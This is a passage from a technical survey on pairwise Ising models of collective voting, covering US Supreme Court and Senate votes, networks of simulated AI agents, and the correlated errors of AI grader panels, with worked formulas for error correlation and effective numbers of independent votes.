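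$S$ is hard to estimate because there are 512 possible voting patterns and some courts left only about 100 votes. Small samples make voting look more predictable than it is, so Lee and colleagues calculated the entropy for samples of different sizes and extrapolated to an unlimited number of votes. $F$ averaged 0.95 across 18 courts, each a period with fixed membership, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

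They also calculated a stricter figure from the chance that two randomly chosen cases have the same voting pattern. Estimating this chance takes far fewer votes, and it sets a minimum for the entropy and so a maximum for the total correlation. The pairs still capture 0.83 of that maximum.

*Bayesian Inference of Minimally Complex Models with Interactions of Arbitrary Order* (2020) supports the emphasis on pairs. It searched the same court's votes for interactions among any number of justices, and the nine strongest it selected each involved only one or two justices.

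### A court of 36 justices

*Strong consensus on US Supreme Court spans a century* (Lee, 2018) extended the model to 36 justices who served between 1946 and 2016, treating them as if they had all sat on one court. Only 248 of the 630 possible pairs had ever voted on the same cases. The model matches the correlations of those pairs and sets every other coupling to zero, so any correlation it gives between two justices who never served together comes through chains of colleagues.

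This imaginary court is unanimous about 10% of the time. For comparison, Lee considered justices who each join a consensus independently with probability 0.89. Nine such justices would roughly match the 36% rate of unanimity on real nine-member courts, but thirty-six would be unanimous only 1.5% of the time.

Lee then compared the pairwise model with W-Nominate, a standard spatial voting model from political science. W-Nominate gives each justice and each case a position in a policy space, which had ten dimensions in this comparison. A justice's chance of voting yes depends on the distance between the two positions. No justice's vote affects another's, so the votes are conditionally independent given the positions and the case. They are correlated across cases only because some justices have similar positions.

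The two models nevertheless gave similar collective patterns. In both, the chance that everyone agrees falls slowly as the group grows. For groups of more than 20, adding 43 justices cuts that chance by a factor of about 2.7 in the pairwise model, and the same drop takes 77 more justices in the spatial model. Both models also produce many rare dissenting coalitions, with nearly the same distribution of frequencies.

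Part of this similarity is built in. W-Nominate is fitted without unanimous votes, so Lee added the pairwise model's rate of unanimity to the spatial model. The slow decline and the tail of dissents are better evidence of similarity, because Lee did not take them from the pairwise model.

The pairwise model also fitted the observed correlations more closely than the spatial model did, with fewer than 1,000 parameters compared with more than 100,000. Much of the spatial model's size comes from giving each case its own position, whereas the pairwise model averages over the cases. The pairwise model is the simpler description, but that doesn't show that the justices influenced each other.

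### From coupling to influence

In their first paper, Lee and colleagues wrote that the model gives a measure of "the influence that justices exert on one another". They imagined one justice signalling a slight lean towards yes while that justice's own average vote stays the same. In the model, the signal shifts each colleague's field in proportion to that colleague's coupling with the justice, and the shifts spread through the rest of the court. They measured influence as the resulting change in the average majority vote. It was highest for the swing voters Anthony Kennedy (0.35) and Sandra Day O'Connor (0.34), and lowest for Stevens (0.13) and Thomas (0.14).

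Nobody observed a justice sending such a signal. The figures look plausible, but the calculation assumes that each coupling represents one justice's effect on another. In the 36-justice paper, Lee rejected that reading: "The couplings do not imply causal interaction between the justices." Any influence between justices would be mixed into the correlations along with everything else that shaped the votes.

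Lee and colleagues had already raised the alternative in an appendix to the first paper. Each justice might respond independently to the merits of each case, and the correlations might arise only because the data pool many different cases. The researchers compared this to sensory neurons that respond to the same stimulus. Even if the neurons aren't connected, their activity is correlated as the stimulus varies, but the correlation disappears if an experimenter holds the stimulus fixed.

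They couldn't hold a case fixed and make the court decide it repeatedly, so they used the version of the model with liberal and conservative labels, in which a field represents each justice's political lean. Its couplings were almost the same, so they concluded that justices such as Scalia and Stevens genuinely tended to vote against each other. But a field is the same in every case, so it can account for a justice who is conservative on average, but not for one whose response depends on whether the case concerns free speech or taxation. The test therefore doesn't rule out most of the common-cause explanation.

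Lee and Cantwell (2024), in *Valence and interactions in judicial voting*, ran a harder test by comparing three models. In the first, justices vote independently once the type of case is known. Every case pushes all the justices towards one side, and each justice's personal bias is added to that push in half the cases and subtracted from it in the other half. The second model has only couplings, and the third combines the first two.

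They compared the models by their evidence, the probability of the data averaged over all the parameter values that seemed plausible before seeing the data. Extra parameters therefore count against a model unless they improve the fit enough. The table gives the logarithm of the evidence, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Model | Second Rehnquist Court (922 votes) | Roberts Court, 2020–2021 (114 votes) |
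|---|---|---|
| Case types and biases, no couplings | −3481.3 | −483.6 |
| Couplings only | −3355.1 | −458.9 |
| Both | −3304.2 | −440.7 |

The combined model outperformed the other models on every court since 1946 with at least 100 votes. The method doesn't seem to detect couplings where there are none. When Lee and Cantwell generated 100 artificial datasets from the model without couplings, the method correctly chose that model every time.

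*Advanced statistical analysis highlights the role of interaction between judges*, a press release from Lee's institute, the Complexity Science Hub, quotes Lee calling the result a "smoking gun" for negotiation and influence. That claim is much stronger than the paper's. According to the paper, shared biases and interactions are difficult to tell apart. The model without couplings had ten parameters and allowed for only two types of case. It did worse in the comparison, which shows that two types are too few to explain the votes, but a model with more types might not need couplings. The artificial datasets can't show whether it would, because they all came from the three models under comparison.

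*Collective contributions to polarized voting* (Lee, 2025) presents a richer model of this kind for the US Senate. In the model, senators vote independently given a shared context, such as the mix of issues in a bill. With three dimensions, there are 27 possible contexts. The model closely reproduced the senators' average votes, their correlations and the distribution of winning margins. In groups of 11 senators from the middle of the range, where votes are hardest to predict, it captured about 90% of the total correlation in sessions from the late 1990s on.

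It did this without any couplings. Lee also shows mathematically that summing over the unknown context produces effective couplings between the voters, along with interactions among larger groups. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, had proved that models with different causal explanations can be mathematically equivalent. A good fit, with or without couplings, therefore can't show whether voters influence each other. Senators do talk to each other, for example, yet a model without interaction succeeds in describing their votes.

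Better evidence that justices influence each other comes from outside the final votes. Lee and Cantwell point out that justices choose cases together, exchange notes while drafting opinions and sometimes change their votes after the first conference. Lee and colleagues cite figures from the Waite Court of 1874–1887, where 40% of the conference votes had at least one dissent but only 9% of the public votes did, so the final votes alone would show only a very united court. Many justices must have changed position between the two votes, whether because a colleague persuaded them or because they preferred not to dissent in public.

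### AI agents that read each other's messages

Influence is easier to study when an experimenter decides who hears from whom and records each change of opinion. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, did this with about 10,000 simulated communities, most with 32 AI agents. The agents either chose between two answers to mathematics problems or said whether they agreed with political statements. Each agent first answered alone. Over the next eight rounds, it read short messages from the agents it was connected to and answered again.

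El and colleagues set the network in advance. A tie could be friendly or unfriendly, and the prompt presented messages from friendly agents as coming from sources that the reader tends to agree with. They then modelled the probability that agent $i$ answers +1 in the next round. In a slightly simplified notation, it is

$$P\big(s_i(t+1)=+1\big)=\sigma\Big(g_i+a\sum_{\text{friendly }j}s_j(t)+b\sum_{\text{unfriendly }j}s_j(t)\Big),$$

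where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The term $g_i$ is the agent's own lean on the question, estimated from numerical summaries of its assigned persona and of the question. The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of friendly and unfriendly ties.

This is again a logistic regression, as in pseudo-likelihood, but it predicts each agent's next answer from the others' current answers. With a single table of votes, it would predict each vote from the others cast on the same occasion. The experimenters already know who is connected, so the data only have to determine a few strengths that all the agents share, rather than a separate coupling for each pair.

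The fitted rule predicted the next answer with a balanced accuracy of 75–86%, depending on the underlying model and the type of question. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to agents that switch and agents that stay, so always predicting "no change" scores 50%. A rule that used only each agent's own lean scored 45–61%. Most of these agents ran on small models, but the fitted rule also scored at least 80% on mixed groups of 64 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

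Time order helps because an answer in round 4 can't have caused a message in round 3, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. If a problem draws every agent towards the same answer at different speeds, the early answers will predict the later ones even if no agent reads the messages. Comparing friendly and unfriendly ties is a better test. The question is the same whatever the sign of a tie, so on randomly drawn networks a common pull from the question should make $a$ and $b$ about equal.

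The two strengths were far from equal. The friendly strength $a$ lay between 0.99 and 3.03 in every setting, while $b$ never exceeded 0.73. For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, $a$ was 3.00 and $b$ was −0.47, so the agents moved towards their friendly contacts and slightly away from unfriendly ones. This difference is good evidence of influence because the experimenters assigned the ties. In one example, the same question ended with one majority in all four runs under one network and the opposite majority in all four runs under another, although El and colleagues say such clear cases are uncommon.

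Their claim about truth is weaker. On mathematics problems, friendly agents that held the correct answer had a stronger pull than friendly agents that held the wrong one, in all four main models. If the effect is real, correct answers sway the agents more than wrong ones do, as Goldman's argument requires, and their agreement adds evidence. But the same pattern would appear if the agents leaned towards the correct answer on their own and the estimate of $g_i$ missed this. Majorities moved from wrong answers to correct ones more often than the reverse, but either explanation can account for that. On political statements, which had no correct answer, the groups drifted towards the political right in three of the four models.

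A more direct test would change one tie, message or starting opinion and check whether the fitted strengths predict what follows. El and colleagues leave this for future work.

### Graders that vote separately

When a developer sends an item to several graders in separate calls, no grader sees another's verdict, so a coupling between their votes can't mean that one grader influenced another. Apart from sampling error, it must come from hidden common causes. These may be features of the item, such as its correctness, difficulty or style, or something in the procedure, such as an edit to the graders' shared prompt halfway through the dataset.

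A developer can run an experiment on graders that Lee and colleagues could not run on the court, by keeping the item and prompts fixed and having every grader mark the item many times. Since each call draws its random numbers separately, the votes in these repeats should be unrelated, just as the activity of unconnected neurons is unrelated when the stimulus is fixed. The correlations in the full table arise because different graders' chances of passing an item rise and fall together from one item to the next.

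The measure of influence from the court study has no causal meaning for such a panel. A grader with strong couplings may help predict the majority, but changing its verdict would not change any other grader's vote. If a developer replaces that grader because the panel agrees too readily, the remaining graders will still share whatever made them agree. But if one grader reads another's verdict before voting, influence is possible, and the developer can test for it by hiding or reversing that verdict on some items.

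## How correlated are the errors of AI graders?

Graders that vote separately can still share mistakes because of hidden common causes. Researchers can measure how often this happens when items have true labels or a good substitute for them. By the usual measure, panels of 9, 21 and 32 graders were each equivalent to roughly two or three independent votes. That measure is easy to misread, and some of the correlation may come from hard items and doubtful labels.

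### The phi coefficient

Statisticians call the error correlation between two graders the phi coefficient. If graders $i$ and $j$ are wrong on shares $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ of the items, and both are wrong on a share $\epsilon_{ij}$, it equals

$$\phi_{ij}=\frac{\epsilon_{ij}-\epsilon_i\epsilon_j}{\sqrt{\epsilon_i(1-\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_j(1-\epsilon_j)}}.$$

Two graders that are each wrong on 20% of items would both be wrong on 4% if their mistakes were unrelated. If they are both wrong on 10%, phi is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.375, and the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong rises from 20% to 50%.

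Phi can reach 1 only if the two graders have equal error rates. If one grader is wrong on 10% of items and the other on 30%, phi cannot exceed 0.51, even if the second grader is wrong on every item the first gets wrong.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose $k$ graders have the same error rate $\epsilon$, and let $\bar\phi$ be the average of phi over all pairs. The share of graders that are wrong varies from item to item, with variance

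$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{k}\big[1+(k-1)\bar\phi\big].$$

For $m$ independent graders, the variance would be $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's *Survey Sampling* (1965). It gives $k$ when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. As the panel grows, the result approaches $1/\bar\phi$, so with a mean correlation of 0.4, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent votes.

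Another version of the effective number of votes divides $k$ by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of phi coefficients. If every pair has the same correlation, this eigenvalue is $1+(k-1)\bar\phi$ and the two versions agree. The eigenvalue version never gives a higher figure than Kish's formula, and it gives a lower one when some graders form a tight cluster. For example, six copies of one model plus three unrelated models have 2.08 effective votes by Kish's formula but 1.5 by the eigenvalue version. In this case the largest eigenvalue depends only on the six copies.

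The effective number of votes can be much smaller than the number of graders that checked the items separately. A panel with five copies of one model and four copies of another, unrelated one makes only two separate checks of each item, and it has 1.98 effective votes. A panel of nine graders that each check every item separately can have almost as few. Suppose each grader has a 5% chance of error on the easy four-fifths of items and a 60% chance on the rest. Their errors are unrelated within each group of items, but phi across all items is 0.36, which gives 2.3 effective votes.

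A high count is no guarantee of quality either. Nine graders that toss coins have nine effective votes.

### Nine models, two effective votes

In May 2026, Kohli applied both formulas to nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models answered 1,000 items from each of the three datasets in ChaosNLI, a collection of short language puzzles with 100 human answers per puzzle. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it is to choose between two hypotheses. Kohli counted a model's vote as wrong if it differed from the most common human answer.

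On MNLI, each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of items. Phi averaged 0.391 across pairs of models and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. The nine models therefore provided 2.18 effective votes (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31) by Kish's formula and 2.16 by the eigenvalue. Five models provided 1.96 on average, so the other four added very little. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, hardly more than the best single model.

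To find out how well independent graders would have done, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed. For each model and group, the study estimated how often the model gives each answer for each true label. It then simulated 10,000 panels per item, drawing each vote independently from those rates. The simulated majority was right on about 94% of items, 22 percentage points more than the real majority.

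The results were similar on the other datasets and on RewardBench, where the models pick the better of two responses, a task closer to ordinary grading.

| Dataset | Mean phi | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single model | Prediction for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
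| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the models had voted independently, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one model dissented.

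Errors can be correlated even when votes are independent given the true label, as in the earlier example of two graders that pass nearly everything. Kohli also calculated the effective number of votes separately for each true label and found 1.90 for entailment, 2.40 for neutral and 1.85 for contradiction. The models' errors therefore remain correlated when the label is held fixed, so their votes are not independent given the label.

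### Prompts, model families and weighted votes

Most changes to the prompt or sampling made almost no difference. On the same MNLI items, Kohli found 2.17 effective votes with a reworded prompt, 2.15 with the answer options in reverse order and 2.17 with more random sampling (a temperature of 0.5 instead of 0). Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors, but did not compare the models' written reasoning to check.

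Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies than between models from the same company. The two OpenAI models had a phi of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different companies. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.603. Those two were both wrong on about 23% of items, compared with the 10% expected if their errors were independent. A panel with only the best model from each company had 1.93 effective votes. The panel contained only two same-company pairs, so the comparison between same-company and different-company pairs is weak evidence.

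Kohli then tried to improve on the majority vote by weighting the models' votes differently. Weighting each model by its accuracy raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2% and changed nothing on the other datasets. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each model's error rates without true labels, did worse than a plain majority on MNLI (70.7%) and slightly better on AlphaNLI (89.5%). Weights chosen to cancel correlated errors raised accuracy to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it to 86.2% on AlphaNLI. Unlike the Ising-based methods discussed later, none of these methods fits couplings between the graders.

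The paper's results suggest a weaker conclusion than its claim that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation. Giving all the weight to the best model closes 46% of the gap to the independent prediction on SNLI, 41% on RewardBench and 33% on AlphaNLI. Finding the best model requires true labels, but so does weighting by accuracy. For six of the nine models, removing that model alone would have made the majority vote on MNLI more accurate.

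### Hard items and doubtful labels

Graders tend to fail together on hard items even if each grader checks properly. Kohli controlled for this by using human disagreement as the measure of difficulty. When Kohli shuffled each model's mistakes among items with similar human disagreement, the mean phi fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes.

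However, human disagreement is only a rough measure of how difficult a sentence is for language models. Most models may get a sentence wrong that people read without trouble, and a control based on human disagreement would count it as easy. Using finer difficulty groups also raised the share of the MNLI accuracy gap that difficulty explained, from 6.8% with three groups to 13.5% with ten. Most of the gap remains unexplained, but this doesn't show that the rest comes from shared bias.

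The direction of the mistakes is better evidence for a shared bias. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, and on 26 of them the panel answered "contradiction" when the annotators had preferred something else. Only 16.5% of all the items were contradictions. Difficulty alone would not obviously make the mistakes favour one answer.

The same 51 items also cast doubt on the labels. Of these items, 36 came from the third of the dataset where human annotators disagreed most, and on 22 fewer than half the annotators had chosen the majority label. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's supposedly wrong answer. Some of the 29 unanimous errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, in which case 9.1% overstates how often the panel was mistaken.

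Kohli estimates that human panels have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. These estimates correspond to mean correlations of 0.08 to 0.16. For each item, the study drew ten of the 100 available labels at random, which treats the annotators as interchangeable. A real panel would have the same ten people throughout, and people with the same training might share habits that random draws average out. The annotators' own votes also decided which answers counted as correct, which gave them an advantage. Careless mistakes could have raised their effective votes too, since random errors lower phi. The comparison suggests that the models' errors are unusually correlated, but the factor of two is only a rough estimate.

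### Shared mistakes across hundreds of models

Phi measures whether two models tend to fail on the same items, but not whether they give the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculated how often two models' wrong answers matched on questions that both got wrong.

In one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a benchmark collection run at Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the other dataset, 349 models answered 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and the corresponding figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both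 got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would often choose the same ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The measure is also useless for pass/fail votes. Two graders that are both wrong about an item must have given the same verdict, so the measure would always be 100%.

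Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies. This effect was small on the Hugging Face data but larger than the company effect on HELM, where an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement.

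Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns. The term $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these two that spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is 0.28. For pass/fail verdicts without probabilities, CAPA equals phi when the two graders have the same error rate.

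They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not an important cause of the trend.

Mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, and neither study rules them out. Suppose the labels on 2% of pass/fail items are wrong, and two graders make unrelated mistakes. If each grader judges 80% of items correctly, the bad labels produce a phi of only 0.04. If each judges 95% correctly, phi is 0.25, because a much larger share of their recorded errors falls on the mislabelled items. This effect could explain some of the convergence among accurate models, and it would grow as models improve.

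Both papers also tested how shared mistakes affect grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, it overrated weaker models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to grade free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every grader gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. A panel of similar models would therefore probably accept some of the same wrong answers, particularly those its members would have given themselves.

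### More votes from the same model

Sampling one model repeatedly is the easiest way to enlarge a panel. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a July 2026 audit, tested repeated sampling on benchmarks where graders pick the better of two responses. On the LLMBar benchmark, the error correlation between repeated votes was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. Five votes from one model are therefore worth about 1.0 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.3 to 1.4 for MiniMax.

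Extra votes raised accuracy only slightly. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of LLMBar items with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

The audit's model of these panels shows how votes can be independent on each item and still highly correlated across items. It assumes that every item has its own probability $q$ of receiving a correct vote, and that repeated votes on the item are independent draws with that probability. Across items, $q$ follows a beta distribution with parameters

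$$\alpha=p\Big(\frac1\rho-1\Big),\qquad \beta=(1-p)\Big(\frac1\rho-1\Big),$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of a single vote and $\rho$ is the error correlation. When $\rho$ is close to 1, $q$ is close to 0 or 1 for almost every item, so the model repeats the same right or wrong answer each time. The predictions of this model had a median error of 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar, while those that assumed independence were off by 7.8. The audit estimated $\rho$ from the same votes it was predicting, which makes a close fit less impressive, but the failure of the independent model is clear.

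Panels that mixed different models also did worse than independent votes would have. The audit concludes that developers should consider how independent the graders' errors are before deciding how many graders to use.

### Larger panels and newer models

Li and colleagues extended the test to 32 models on the same three ChaosNLI tasks. The panel had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, no more than the panel of nine. The 32 models' mix of answers matched the mix from the 100 annotators as closely as that of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen annotators. In the variety of their errors, the models were equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 annotators. The same votes can therefore give very different counts, depending on what is being matched.

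They also found that the most accurate models don't always make the best panel. Starting with the five or seven most accurate, they replaced at most two with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd. This made the errors 25–56% more varied by their measure and the majority vote 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The search for better panels relied on true labels, so a developer would need some to repeat it.

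Rao and Callison-Burch (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026) tested whether a grader built differently makes different mistakes. They compared three newer language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. They took Jev's 84 most confident errors, all from tasks that mostly use graded scales. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%).

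The expected figure was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human rating. This is a stricter baseline than random guessing because it accounts for any tendency the graders share to be too harsh. Larger models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. The original three models repeated 86.5% of the confident errors made by a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, compared with an expected 47.9%.

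Confident errors are an extreme sample, however. The language models repeated Jev's errors as a whole between 9 and 34 percentage points more often than expected. The labels here are also uncertain, since 62 of the 72 confident errors on items with several human raters were on items where the raters disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch also combined the graders into juries and took the median verdict, but no jury was significantly more accurate than its best member.

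Low agreement between graders doesn't make a panel better. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to compare two versions of a chatbot's answer and predict where people would prefer an advertisement to appear. The models agreed only moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.4. They matched the human choice (one version, the other or a tie) only 44–50% of the time, and a majority vote of all eight was significantly less accurate than one small model trained on human choices. On average, 31% of their verdicts were inconsistent when the two versions swapped places. Unstable verdicts like these reduce agreement between graders without adding evidence.

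A more successful panel had almost as few effective votes as Kohli's. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported statements such as "colour: silver". The mean error correlation among the 21 graders was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. Yet the majority vote agreed with the final labels on 95.0% of items, and no single grader did better. The labels are somewhat biased towards the panel, because experts reviewed only the items where the majority disagreed with the label from the program that generated the data.

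An expert also checked 100 unanimous verdicts and overturned none, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. These verdicts had additional support because all 100 came from items where the panel agreed with the generating program, and the questions were more factual than those in ChaosNLI. Still, 9.1% of the unanimous answers were wrong in one study and at most a few per cent in the other, although both panels had between two and three effective votes. The average correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often a unanimous panel is wrong, as a later section explains.

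## Can votes alone tell shared truth from shared bias?

The studies of correlated errors all needed true labels or a stand-in for them. A developer who runs a panel usually has neither, because the panel is meant to replace human marking. Without further assumptions, votes alone can show how strongly the graders' judgments are correlated, but not whether the graders agree because they found the truth or because they share a bias.

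### Summing over the unknown label

The argument starts from a model in which both the truth and shared habits affect the votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues give a panel one Ising model for good items and another for bad ones. In a simpler version of their model, the couplings are the same for both kinds of item and only the fields change. If pass and fail are also symmetric, the votes in ±1 coding follow

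$$P(s\mid y)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(y\sum_i a_is_i+\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}s_is_j\Big).$$

$a_i$ measures how strongly grader $i$'vote depends on the true label. With the other votes held fixed, the grader's odds of passing an item are $e^{4a_i}$ times as high for a good item as for a bad one. The label-conditional coupling $W_{ij}$ measures how strongly the votes of graders $i$ and $j$ are linked once the label is fixed. If every $W_{ij}$ is zero, the graders are conditionally independent given the label, and a grader that is right on 80% of items has $a_i=0.693$.

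Without labels, we see only how often each vote pattern occurs across good and bad items together. When the two kinds of item are equally common, that is half of one probability plus half of the other:

$$P(s)=\tfrac12P(s\mid +1)+\tfrac12P(s\mid -1)=\frac1Z\cosh\Big(\sum_i a_is_i\Big)\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}s_is_j\Big).$$

Here $\cosh x$ is the average of $e^x$ and $e^{-x}$. The constant $Z$ is the same for both labels because reversing the label and all the votes leaves the formula unchanged.

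The label has gone from the formula, but its effect remains in the cosh term. For small $x$, $\ln\cosh x\approx x^2/2$. Squaring the sum $\sum_i a_is_i$ gives a constant plus $2a_ia_js_is_j$ for each pair, since $s_i^2=1$. Therefore

$$\ln P(s)\approx\text{constant}+\sum_{i<j}\big(W_{ij}+a_ia_j\big)s_is_j.$$

This is an ordinary Ising model with couplings

$$J_{ij}\approx W_{ij}+a_ia_j.$$

Accuracy and shared habit both add to the coupling between two graders. A coupling of 0.09 could come from two graders that share no habit and are each right on about 65% of items ($a=0.3$), from two graders that ignore the truth and share a habit with $W=0.09$, or from any mixture of accuracy and shared habit that adds up to 0.09.

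The approximation requires weak tracking. For a panel of two there is an exact formula:

$$J_{12}=W_{12}+\operatorname{artanh}\big(\tanh a_1\tanh a_2\big).$$

If the two graders are each right on 80% of items and share no habit, the coupling is 0.377, whereas the approximation gives 0.480. The coupling is still the sum of a part from shared habit and a part from the truth.

### Two panels with identical votes

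A richer statistic than the coupling would not separate shared truth from shared bias either, as an example with two panels of five graders shows.

In panel A, each grader reads the truth with 80% reliability, independently of the others. In panel B, each grader reads a shared impression of the item, such as whether the answer sounds confident, with the same reliability. The impression is favourable for half of the items and matches the truth on 70% of all items, so each grader in panel B is right on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of items.

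To find the probability of a vote pattern, we average over the truth in panel A and over the impression in panel B. Both take two values equally often, and both affect the votes in exactly the same way. All 32 vote patterns therefore have the same probabilities in the two panels, although the verdicts differ greatly in quality:

| Split of votes | Share of items, either panel | Majority right in panel A | Majority right in panel B |
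|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 32.8% | 99.9% | 70.0% |
| 4–1 | 41.6% | 98.5% | 69.4% |
| 3–2 | 25.6% | 80.0% | 62.0% |

Every statistic of the votes depends only on the 32 pattern probabilities, which are the same for both panels, so no statistic can distinguish them. A pairwise model fitted to all five graders has couplings of 0.204 for either panel. It also predicts unanimous verdicts 35.2% of the time for both, when the actual rate is 32.8%, so its error doesn't distinguish them either. Collecting more items would only give more precise estimates of the same 32 probabilities.

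Methods that estimate a hidden label from the votes face the same problem. The Dawid–Skene method, which assumes conditional independence, would estimate that every grader in both panels is right on 80% of items and that a unanimous verdict is 99.9% certain to be correct. For panel B, the label it estimates would be the impression rather than the truth.

The 70% match is only one possibility. If the impression matched the truth on half of the items, a unanimous verdict would be worth no more than a coin toss. At 30%, it would be wrong 70% of the time. More generally, the probability of a vote pattern and a label together is

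$$P(s,y)=P(s)\,P(y\mid s).$$

A vote table determines $P(s)$, but the probability that an item is good given its votes can take any values without changing the table. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, reach the same conclusion about language models in general. They call observable agreement "not identifiable with respect to independence", because models may agree through separate reasoning, exposure to the same test questions in training, or something else their training had in common.

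### What true labels add

With labels, two graders from each panel are enough to show the difference. Without labels, the coupling between them is 0.377 in both panels. The votes on good items alone look like this:

| Votes on good items | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 64% | 46% |
| Only the first passes | 16% | 16% |
| Only the second passes | 16% | 16% |
| Both fail | 4% | 22% |

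The formula for a coupling between two graders gives

$$W_A=\tfrac14\ln\frac{0.64\times0.04}{0.16\times0.16}=0,\qquad W_B=\tfrac14\ln\frac{0.46\times0.22}{0.16\times0.16}\approx0.344.$$

Bad items give the same values by symmetry. In panel A, the whole coupling of 0.377 comes from the truth. In panel B, the truth contributes only 0.033, and the remaining 0.344 comes from the part of the impression unrelated to the truth. The error correlation is zero in panel A, so the five graders have 5 effective votes. In panel B it is 0.32, which leaves about 2.2 effective votes.

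A few labels are enough to tell such different panels apart. If an expert checks ten randomly chosen unanimous verdicts from each panel, panel A gets all ten right 99% of the time and panel B about 3% of the time. A smaller difference would need more labels.

The labels should also come from the kind of work the panel will grade. Kim and colleagues recommend using true labels to calibrate each combination of grader and graded model, because graders can overrate models from their own company. In the example, the impression may match the truth for 90% of one model's answers and 60% of another's.

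Kuai and colleagues also used questions with known answers. They tested 18 models from six families and counted how often two models failed together beyond what question difficulty would explain. When one model graded another's answers to a separate set of questions, it tended to accept too many if the two shared more of these excess failures, with a correlation of about 0.5.

However, their measure of difficulty is the share of the other models that fail the question, so a blind spot common to all 18 models would count as difficulty. The method can detect a habit that two models share, but not one that every model has.

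### Couplings as hidden causes

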